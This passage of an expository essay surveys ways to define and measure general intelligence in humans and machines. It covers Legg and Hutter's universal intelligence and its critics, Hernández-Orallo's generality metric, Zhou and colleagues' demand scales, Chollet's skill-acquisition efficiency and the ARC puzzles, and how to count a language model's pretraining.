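Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (first version September 2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue that Occam's razor is not an adequate basis for them. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that the universe contains both simple and complex things, from particles to galaxies. They also find "simplicity" too vague, since people interpret it in very different ways.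 Machine-learning theorists have defended a preference for simple hypotheses because it helps a learner generalise, but they do not assume that the truth is simple.

The complaint about vagueness is weaker against Legg and Hutter, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine. The example of galaxies is not decisive, since short laws can generate very complicated results. But the demand for a foundation is fair. A rule for learning can be useful without describing how common different environments are, and giving one environment a thousand times the weight of another in Υ needs some justification.

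Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and first discards every "dominated" action, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This step would discard nothing if the list included all computable environments, because it is the same test as Pareto optimality, and Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in that setting. Decision theory becomes useful only after someone has narrowed the list of states, which again means choosing which environments matter.

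### Reasons for choosing some tasks over others

Micah Goldblum and co-authors defended simplicity empirically in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible noise, whereas the datasets people want to learn from are highly structured. The researchers showed that neural networks also favour simplicity. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorem is true but has little bearing on real learning, because almost all the problems it averages over are ones that nobody faces.

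This is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that each field must have its own learning algorithm, but it helps Υ less. A difference of a few hundred bits between reference machines is negligible for a dataset of many millions of bits. But Υ gets most of its value from environments with descriptions only a few bits long, where such a difference can determine the result. The evidence also comes from this world, so it supports weighting environments by how often they arise here more directly than it supports a formula over all computable environments.

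In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed "pragmatic general intelligence", which keeps the idea of expected success but weights environments and goals by how likely a particular system is to meet them. Hibbard illustrates the appeal of this weighting with self-driving cars. He writes that nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, because a system that starts with knowledge of Earth's roads would drive better, even though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

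Weighting environments by how often a system encounters them makes the choice of reference machine much less important, but the resulting scores are harder to compare. Suppose the specialist from the earlier example spends 90% of its time in the 10-bit environment and divides the rest between the other two. It scores 0.9, and the generalist, judged by the same weights, scores 0.145. A thermostat could score even higher in the one environment it encounters. Such a score measures how well a system suits its environments, and it indicates generality only if those environments are varied.

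François Chollet instead restricts the scope to tasks relevant to humans. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which concerns how well a system learns within a chosen scope, and he accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Restricting the scope to human-relevant tasks lets test designers check with human volunteers that a task is solvable, but it also means that the measure excludes abilities humans lack.

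### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025, two prominent figures in AI argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. He had held this view since at least 2020, when *Human ≠ AGI* quoted him as saying that rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence exist but general intelligence does not. That paper argues that there are tasks no human could learn, and that a machine limited to the human range would be human-level AI rather than AGI.

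Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it is learning, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it more impressive that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game.

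Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and add that it would not matter if it were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple counting supports the second point. A rule that answers yes or no to every pattern of 40 bits must specify about a trillion answers, and nearly all such rules have no description much shorter than the full list.

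Both men make true claims, but neither standard is much use for measuring intelligence. Many systems, including the toy programming language BF, can compute anything computable if given unlimited resources. No physical system can solve most possible problems with limited resources, so failing to do so doesn't distinguish humans from other systems. A useful standard would fall between these extremes and compare how many of the problems that matter each system can learn to solve with the resources it has.

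Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because strong ability across all computable environments would need infinite resources. They argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is true if every task gets an equal share of the energy, but Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, weights tasks very unequally. Their definition also requires no minimum score, so finite resources only prevent an agent from reaching the maximum.

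Their own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), is the capacity to learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They say it is close to Chollet's definition, except that they won't call it general and don't want to use human intelligence as the benchmark. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialists to do best, as AlphaFold did in predicting protein structures, because unrelated tasks compete for a model's capacity. They grant, however, that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

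The word "useful" in this proposal affects how much each task counts, as the reference machine does in Υ. Goldfeder and colleagues include it to exclude endless pointless tasks, but leave its definition to others, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, yet their measure can't rank systems without it. If one system learns protein folding in a day and laundry folding in a year, and another does the reverse, which is more adaptable depends on how much each task matters. No theorem supplies those weights, so whoever designs a measure has to justify them by its purpose, whether that is comparing learning algorithms, matching human abilities or predicting which jobs a machine could do.

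## Generality as even performance up to a level of difficulty

A weighted total can't distinguish a system that does fairly well everywhere from one that excels at some tasks and fails at others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into two measurements. Capability is the level of difficulty a system can reach, and generality is how evenly it succeeds on tasks up to that level.

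They bring in difficulty because comparing scores task by task can mislead. In one of their examples, two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly across six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets something right in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But the second reliably answers the easy questions and fails on harder ones, whereas the first gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones.

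### Plotting success against difficulty

The practice of relating success to difficulty comes from item response theory (IRT), a branch of psychometrics that models how likely a person of a given ability is to answer a given question, or item, correctly. In the simplest version,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))),

where a is the person's ability and d is the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If the item is one unit easier, the chance rises to 73%, and if it is one unit harder, it falls to 27%. For one person and many items, this gives an S-shaped curve that falls as difficulty rises.

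IRT estimates ability and difficulty from the same answers, which is circular, since an item counts as hard if able people fail it and people count as able if they solve hard items. Statisticians get round this by assuming a shape for the curve and a distribution of abilities. The estimates then depend on who took the test, and a reliable analysis needs well over 200 test-takers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead start from a measure of difficulty, h, and plot a system's average success at each level, ψ(h), without assuming any shape. This works for a single system. Its capability is the area under the curve:

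Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

To measure generality, they also calculate M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, in which a success counts for more the harder the task. The spread and generality are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S.

The subtraction compares the system with an ideal one of the same capability, which solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond. For the ideal system, M is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Any other curve with the same area replaces some successes on easier tasks with successes on harder ones, which raises M.

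Suppose system A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, while system B solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10 and none beyond. Both have a capability of 5. For A, M is 12.5 and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For B, M is 25 and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The table adds four more systems.

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
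| A | All up to 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half of those up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| D | All up to 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| E | 80% of those up to 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| F | None up to 5, then all from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For a curve that never rises, the spread is also the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the system starts to fail. B behaves as if it started to fail half the kinds of task at difficulty 0 and the other half at difficulty 10. The average of these two difficulties is 5, and each is 5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 5.

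System E is the most capable in the table, yet it fails a fifth of even the easiest tasks. D is perfectly general but weak. It can do a very wide range of simple tasks and nothing else, so a definition of AGI based on this generality metric would also have to set a minimum capability. High generality does make a system predictable. Knowing a task's difficulty is enough to tell whether A will solve it, while B still has a fifty-fifty chance.

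The metric doesn't show why a system is uneven. B might know half of all subjects perfectly, or it might succeed at random half the time in every subject. The metric also depends on which tasks are chosen, so a chess engine tested only on chess problems could score as highly general.

This kind of generality differs from the g factor, which describes correlations across a population rather than any individual. A population with a strong g can still contain a few extreme specialists. Populations of AI systems are also arbitrary, since anyone can add a hundred copies of one program and change the factors for all the others. In the supplement to a later paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) mention two factor analyses of language models, one that found three factors and one that found a single factor.

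### Results for humans, other animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to data from very different tests. To compare results across the tests, they rescaled generality to run from −1, for a system that solves only the hardest tasks, to +1, for a system like A. A system that does equally well at every difficulty, like B, gets 0.

In one study, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, with difficulty judged by features such as size and the number of steps needed. Their average generality was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. On letter sequences from the original C-test, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capability on these sequences, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult arithmetic progressions and missed easy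 sequences of other types.

In an image-recognition experiment with people, macaques and six neural networks, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques always got more than 60% of the least distorted images right, but none of the networks did. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 odours had nearly flat curves, without the sudden drop expected if memory had a fixed capacity. Researchers often score this test as if it did, by counting how many odours a rat gets right before its first mistake.

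Across thirteen analyses, the correlation between capability and generality was within 0.17 of zero in nine and clearly negative in only one, which supports treating them as separate quantities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but the evidence is thinner. Several programs in the letter test gave the same letter every time, and in a reinforcement learning test, Q-learning agents were more general than people of similar capability. None of the experiments included a modern language model.

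### Where the measure of difficulty comes from

Any system would count as perfectly general if "easy" were defined as whatever that system solves. A reference machine can be designed to favour a particular agent in the same way. The metric therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the systems being compared.

Reasonable measures of difficulty can disagree about which system is most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classified iris flowers into three species. When a flower counted as difficult because similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When difficulty was the number of conditions needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different type of classifier. A low generality score can mean either that the system's performance is uneven or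 that the difficulty measure is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for that system.

Difficulty can be measured by human success rates, which are available for many tests and don't depend on any AI system. But these rates reflect human limitations. People find it harder to multiply two 12-digit numbers than to recognise a cup, so a machine with a good memory can look uneven because its weaknesses differ from ours. Basing difficulty on the results of the systems being tested is worse, because it partly guarantees that they will do better on the "easy" items. This may help explain why average generality was between 0.74 and 0.91 on the video games and primate tests, where difficulty was based on test results, but between 0.28 and 0.54 on the mazes, letters, images and odours, where it was based on the tasks themselves.

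Measuring difficulty by solution length, as both versions of the C-test do, does not rely on any population, but it cannot be applied to many tasks. A computer can search for the shortest rule behind a letter sequence, but no comparable search exists for measuring how difficult it is to advise a client or console a friend.

### Rating what each item demands

Another approach is to rate what each item requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this on a large scale in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026). They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a description and three examples for every level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and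 how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For instance, a question with ten simple additions leaves more room for error than a question with one, but requires no better arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The ratings do not depend on which systems pass or fail an item, although GPT-4o was also one of the 15 language models tested. The others ranged from the old and weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and included Llama models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

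Zhou and colleagues plot each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale, then fit a curve. For level 3 of natural science, for example, they use only items whose other demands are no higher than 3, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on natural science is 4.3. It got 62% of the relevant items right, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating every level-5 item 500 times would lower this score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability estimate is much less sensitive than an average score to the mix of easy and hard items.

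The ratings also explain some puzzling benchmark results. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard version, though all three are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. On the scales for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning, the model's abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands 2 or less on these scales, while hard OlymMATH items demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, which requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge.

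To test whether the ratings could predict success on unseen items, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each language model, using its results on other items. They measured accuracy as how often the predictor gave a higher probability to an item the language model had solved than to one it had failed, so guessing would score 50%. The predictor scored 84% on new items from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A version of Llama fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the predictor on familiar tasks but scored only 79% on new tasks and fell much further behind on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

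These results are good evidence that the rated demands capture much of what makes items hard for language models. They are less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the predictor was trained on the item ratings and each model's past results rather than on the 18 abilities. On new benchmarks, its accuracy dropped most for the reasoning models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very difficult items. The shortage also makes high ability scores uncertain. The fitting procedure assumes that success falls to zero at level 20 and gives this assumption half the weight in every curve, so an estimate above 5 depends heavily on it. Since o1 got 84% of the whole set right, the battery would need harder items to measure the much stronger models of late 2026.

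Zhou and colleagues point out that their profiles could be used to calculate generality. This could mean applying the 2021 metric to each of the 18 curves, or checking whether the 18 abilities are equally high, which is closer to penalizing uneven scores across domains. These methods can give different results, because a model whose success dropped sharply at level 5 in reasoning and at level 2 in social knowledge would be very general on each scale but uneven across them.

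Other researchers have begun to use the ratings for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test items that are cheaper to run. Hernández-Orallo has moved further from a single threshold for AGI. In August 2026, he led an article in *Science* with colleagues from Cambridge, Princeton, MIT and Google DeepMind. According to Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA*, the article criticises the preoccupation with whether AI matches or exceeds humans as a continuation of the Turing test. It proposes describing the varied cognitive profiles of AI systems, and studying how people think when they work with AI and whether a system leaves society better off. Such a profile can show which demands a system meets and at what level, but someone would still have to decide which profile counts as AGI.

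## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Two systems can show the same abilities on a test even though one needed far more prior knowledge and experience to acquire them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a machine-learning engineer at Google, argued that intelligence should therefore be defined as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on tasks that require difficult generalization, per unit of prior knowledge and experience.

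### Why skill is not enough

Engineers can give a machine a skill without giving it much ability to learn. They can build the knowledge in, as with a noughts-and-crosses program that contains the right move for every position, or they can supply unlimited practice. A program that stores past cases and copies the answer from the most similar one will do well at many fixed tasks if it has enough cases. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a fraction of the game's characters, and some people found ways to beat it reliably soon after the public could play against it.

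If enough built-in knowledge or enough practice can raise skill at a task to any level, a high score doesn't distinguish a system that learns well from one that was given a lot of either. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's benchmark, says developers can "buy" skill this way. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must control for both knowledge and practice.

The argument is strongest for a task that developers know in advance and whose future cases resemble past ones. It is weaker for a task like running a company, where nobody knows how much practice would be enough. It shows only that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, so skill could still be part of intelligence.

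Chollet therefore cares about how far a system can go beyond what it was prepared for. He describes a spectrum that starts with no generalization, as in the noughts-and-crosses program. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalizes locally, and a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly. Extreme generalization, at the far end, extends to kinds of task that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) suggests that Chollet may be assuming some abstract similarity between the known and the unknown. He probably has to assume this, since the no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning about cases that have nothing in common with earlier ones.

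### A human scope instead of a universal scale

Legg and Hutter describe universal intelligence as "in no way anthropocentric". Chollet restricts his measure to human-relevant tasks, which makes it openly human-centred. He accepts this because he thinks all intelligence is specialised to some range of tasks. His example is finding a route through a set of points on a map. People are good at finding a short route, but when they have to find the longest one, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems can be stated in almost the same way, but humans presumably have useful built-in assumptions about only one of them.

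On this view, a system can be called general only relative to a stated scope. Based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, ARC Prize defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, this definition sets a threshold, but applying it requires a way to measure human learning efficiency.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that benchmarking against humans makes the definition anthropocentric. This is a problem for comparing octopuses with machines, but it matters less for judging whether a machine can learn what people can.

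### Tasks, learners and skill programs

Chollet's formal definition separates the system that learns from the program that performs the task. A task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback. An "intelligent system" learns from the feedback and writes a "skill program", which produces the responses. The intelligent system is like someone who learns a card game and writes instructions for a friend. The instructions are the skill program, and the test is how well the friend plays by following them.

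During the training phase, the system writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself and write another program. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. For the evaluation phase, the system produces one final program, which it can't rewrite afterwards, though the program can store information during the evaluation. The program's score is the system's skill at the task.

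The rest of the formalism measures information by relative Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x from the input y. If x is a photograph and y is its mirror image, K(x | y) is small because the program only has to flip y.

Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ, in the evaluation. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a share of the length of S:

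- Priors, P, measure how much of S the system's initial state already accounts for: P = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S).
- Experience, E, measures the relevant new information that the system receives in training. At each step, one takes K(S | system) − K(S | system, new data), then adds up the results and divides by K(S).
- Generalization difficulty, G, measures how much of S is missing from the best simple answer to the training material. If R is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations, G = K(S | R) / K(S).

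Only relevant information counts towards priors and experience, so knowing French history doesn't add to a system's priors for chess. Repeating a lesson the system has already learned adds nothing to its experience, but if the system forgets the lesson and needs it again, the same information counts twice.

Simplicity plays a different role in Chollet's measure than in universal intelligence. If the simplest program that fits the training material also solves the evaluation, generalization difficulty (G) is close to zero and the system gets almost no credit. The system earns credit for succeeding where that program would fail.

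### The formula

Chollet gives one version of the formula for reaching a sufficient level of skill and another for reaching the best possible level. With slightly simplified symbols, the version for sufficient skill is:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p(C) × G / (P + E) ].

The average runs over every task in the chosen scope, so the result is relative to that scope. For each task, θ_T is the level of skill that counts as sufficient, and ω_T is the value the measure's designer places on reaching it. The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system to that level, with each curriculum weighted by its probability, p(C). A curriculum that leaves the system below θ_T adds nothing, so a system that can never learn a task gets zero for it.

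The fraction at the end represents efficiency. It rises when the evaluation goes further beyond the training material, and falls when the system needs more built-in knowledge or more information to succeed at it.

Suppose two systems learn a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both reach the same sufficient skill level, and the task has the same value for both, so ω and θ can be set to 1. Each system has only one possible curriculum.

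| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start | 20 bits, P = 0.2 | 80 bits, P = 0.8 |
| Relevant new information in training | 20 bits, E = 0.2 | 10 bits, E = 0.1 |
| Part of the solution missing from the best simple answer to the training | 60 bits, G = 0.6 | 10 bits, G = 0.1 |
| Score | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

A and B would tie on a test of skill, but A's intelligence score is 13.5 times B's. Part of the gap comes from the training material, which can lower a learner's score by making generalization unnecessary. G depends on the task and the curriculum, not on the learner, so the two systems must have had different training, and B practised on cases much closer to the evaluation. If B had succeeded with the same priors and experience but with training as unhelpful as A's, with G at 0.6, it would have scored 0.67.

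### Core knowledge and the original ARC puzzles

Comparing a machine with a person requires some account of what the person starts with. Chollet takes his from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that humans are born with a few systems of knowledge or are primed to acquire them very early. He uses four:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect one another by contact
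- agents, which pursue goals
- number, including counting, comparing and simple arithmetic with small quantities
- geometry, including shapes, symmetry, direction, and being inside or outside something

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes the usual method. Researchers show an infant a scene until the infant loses interest, then show a scene that differs in one respect. If the infant looks longer again, they infer that the infant has noticed the difference. This method can test, for example, whether infants detect that two objects occupy the same space. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants also expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, and expect both agents and objects to be solid. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure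 of intelligence*, quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler as suggesting there may be a fifth system, for social partners.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published with the 2019 paper, to require only this kind of knowledge. Its puzzles use coloured grids with no words or cultural symbols. Each puzzle usually has about three demonstrations, each showing an input grid and the correct output grid. For each new input, the test-taker then has three attempts to produce the output grid, with the right size and every cell correct. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Of the 1,000 original puzzles, 400 were for training, 400 were for public evaluation, and Chollet kept 200 private.

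In one type of puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Suppose the blue shape is below the red one in the first demonstration, to its right in the second and above it in the third, so the red shape moves down, then right, then up. In the test grid, the blue shape is on the left. A person quickly sees that the red shape should move left until it touches the blue one, though no demonstration showed that direction. A program with separate rules for down, right and up would get every demonstration right but fail the test.

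The format follows the definition without calculating any of its terms. Restricting the puzzles to core knowledge is meant to equalise priors, the small number of demonstrations limits experience, and keeping some puzzles private makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular tasks. How well these controls work for systems trained on much of the internet, and what those systems' scores mean, are separate questions.

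### Problems with the formal version

The computer scientist Gurevich admires Chollet's paper but finds the mathematics "not convincing", partly because no program can approximate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed error. He also objects that the constant in the invariance theorem, which is tolerable for a single length, can greatly distort a ratio of lengths. For example, a task might have a generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one programming language. In another language, where every length is a million bits greater, its difficulty would be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

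The choice of language also distorts the whole score. Suppose a language adds 900 bits to every length in the example with systems A and B. The differences that define priors and experience don't change, but the solution is now 1,000 bits long. A scores 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 and B scores 0.91 / 0.09 ≈ 10, so A's lead shrinks from 13.5 times to 2.4 times. With other numbers, the order can change. In the original language, a system with 60 bits of generalization and 80 bits of priors and experience scores 0.75, while one with 20 bits of generalization and 40 bits of priors and experience scores 0.5. In the longer language, the first system scores 12 and the second scores 23.

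A carefully chosen language would avoid such extreme cases, as Gurevich accepts. But even in the puzzle with the red and blue shapes, the amount of generalization required depends on the language. If it has a short command for "move towards", the general rule may be shorter than the three separate ones, and the puzzle then requires little generalization, whereas the puzzle may require a lot if the language can only describe individual cells.

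The three quantities are also less independent than they appear in the example. Suppose A is a deterministic program and finishes its training with the 100-bit solution itself. Anyone with a copy of the initial system and its training data could recover the solution by rerunning A. The solution would then contain almost no information beyond those two sources, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. A's priors and experience should therefore add up to roughly 100 bits, apart from some overhead, rather than the 40 in the example. The total could stay at 40 if A made a lucky random choice, or if it found a longer program with the same skill that reveals little about the shortest one. Otherwise P + E can't fall much below 1, and the score can't be much higher than G, which describes the training material more than the learner. Chollet wants to reward working out something that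 nobody supplied, but by Kolmogorov complexity a conclusion contains almost no information beyond the premises that lead to it.

The main formula also leaves out computation. Two systems with the same priors, experience and training get the same score even if one finds the solution in a second and the other takes a year. Chollet acknowledges the omission and mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) objects more fundamentally that Chollet's measure is "highly subjective" because it treats intelligence as a property of software, although success also depends on the hardware that runs the software and the environment that judges the result. He prefers to define intelligence as adaptation by the whole system, taking into account how much energy it needs. One could reply that Chollet's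 "intelligent system" might include a body, but that would make its initial information even harder to measure.

The task values, ω, are subjective by design, and changing them can reverse a ranking, as changing the weights in other measures can. For example, one system might score 1.5 for learning puzzles and 0.1 for learning to hold a conversation, while another scores 0.5 for each. The first system ranks higher if the two tasks have equal values, but lower if conversation is worth five times as much as puzzles.

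### Whether learning efficiency is what people mean by intelligence

A system that knows almost nothing can get a very high score if it would reach the required skill after a little training. With P and E both at 0.05 and G at 0.6, it would score 6, four times A's score. Chen finds this sort of result hard to accept. Many studies show that children learn better than adults, so Chen argues that on this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Chollet's formula doesn't imply this for every task, since children can't reach the required skill at many things adults can learn. But it gives adults no credit for the knowledge that makes them more useful, and whether it should is part of a wider dispute over learning and competence.

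Chen's other objections vary in strength. One is that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than humans, because they can quickly memorise hundreds of thousands of items. But memorising scores almost nothing in Chollet's formula, because the experience is large and the generalization difficulty is close to zero. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet's position on data is the opposite, since the formula lowers a system's score for every relevant bit of data it needs.

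A better objection is that learning curves can cross. Chen imagines one student who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material, and another who starts slowly but is faster after that point. Chollet's formula can rank them only after someone has set the required skill level. The first student may rank higher at a threshold of 90% and the second at 99%, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

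Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though he thinks it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. He also thinks Chollet's definition could do without its formal foundation, which could still serve as motivation and inspiration. Chollet offers the definition as a useful way to direct research and doesn't claim that it is the "one true" definition.

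When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. The closest answer in Chollet's paper is general fluid intelligence, since he presents ARC as a test of a human-like form of it. Psychologists have measured fluid intelligence in people for decades, but in the CHC model it is only one of the broad abilities below g.

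## How to count prior knowledge, training data and computation

Chollet's formula divides by the priors and experience a system needs to learn a task, so anyone applying it must decide what to include in each. This is especially hard for large language models because, before they are given a puzzle, they have already learned to predict text from an enormous collection during pretraining.

### Whether pretraining is priors or experience

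Suppose a language model is given three demonstrations of a new grid puzzle and then solves the test grid. How fast it learned depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the trained model, pretraining is part of its priors and its experience is the three examples, so it learns as fast as a person who needs the same three. If the learner is the untrained network together with its training procedure, it starts with almost no priors and its experience is trillions of words plus the three examples, so the same result counts as very slow learning.

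Chollet's formula seems to avoid the problem because it counts both. Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and the model gets 75 bits from pretraining and 25 from the demonstrations.

| | Pretraining as priors | Pretraining as experience |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0.75 | About 0 |
| Experience, E | 0.25 | About 1 |
| Generalization difficulty, G | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score, G / (P + E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

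The sum of P and E is the same in both columns, but G may differ because it depends on the training material. The simplest program that fits three demonstrations can be crude and miss much of the solution. If the training material also includes all the pretraining data, the program must handle any similar puzzles there too, so it will probably contain more of the solution.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model. In practice, people count examples or words, and the total may be three examples or trillions of words, depending on whether they include pretraining. Chollet's 2019 rule was that a test should assume a fixed set of priors and exclude systems with more extensive ones. If pretraining counts as priors, a strict reading of this rule would exclude every large language model from ARC.

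Systems without pretraining largely avoid the problem of counting prior training data. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the ARC puzzles, describes one such system, CompressARC, a tiny network that learns each puzzle from scratch. It solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzle set. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2, scored 24% at only about $0.20 per puzzle, but its developers had prepared it with 266,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered samples.

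### What a person brings to a puzzle

An adult who solves a puzzle from three examples has also had years of practice at seeing and reasoning, and has a brain shaped by evolution. Chollet counts what evolution supplies as priors but expects it to be limited, because evolution can pass on only information that affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a model's training text takes up thousands of times more space. Pretraining is therefore a poor match for evolution if we count the information passed on, but counting all the lives and deaths that went into selecting the genome would give a very different answer.

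Children hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, and gives an approximate upper bound of 30–40 million by age three. For age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses about 100 million words, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates between 100 million and a billion. Many current models train on around 10^12 to 10^13 words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). The low end of that range is about a thousand times the highest estimate for a 13-year-old.

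But children also see, touch things and get answers when they speak, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats the comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Years of seeing probably help more with a grid puzzle than years of hearing speech, and researchers have no agreed way to convert hours of sight into an equivalent number of words.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training models on the language children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) did this with transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models made acceptable progress on grammar, but they improved less on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. *Children, but not language models* found that children learn words faster over time, while models don't, even when trained on speech addressed to children. These results suggest that current models need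 more language than children do, but they don't show whether children's advantage comes from evolution, their other senses or a better way of learning.

### The o3-preview run

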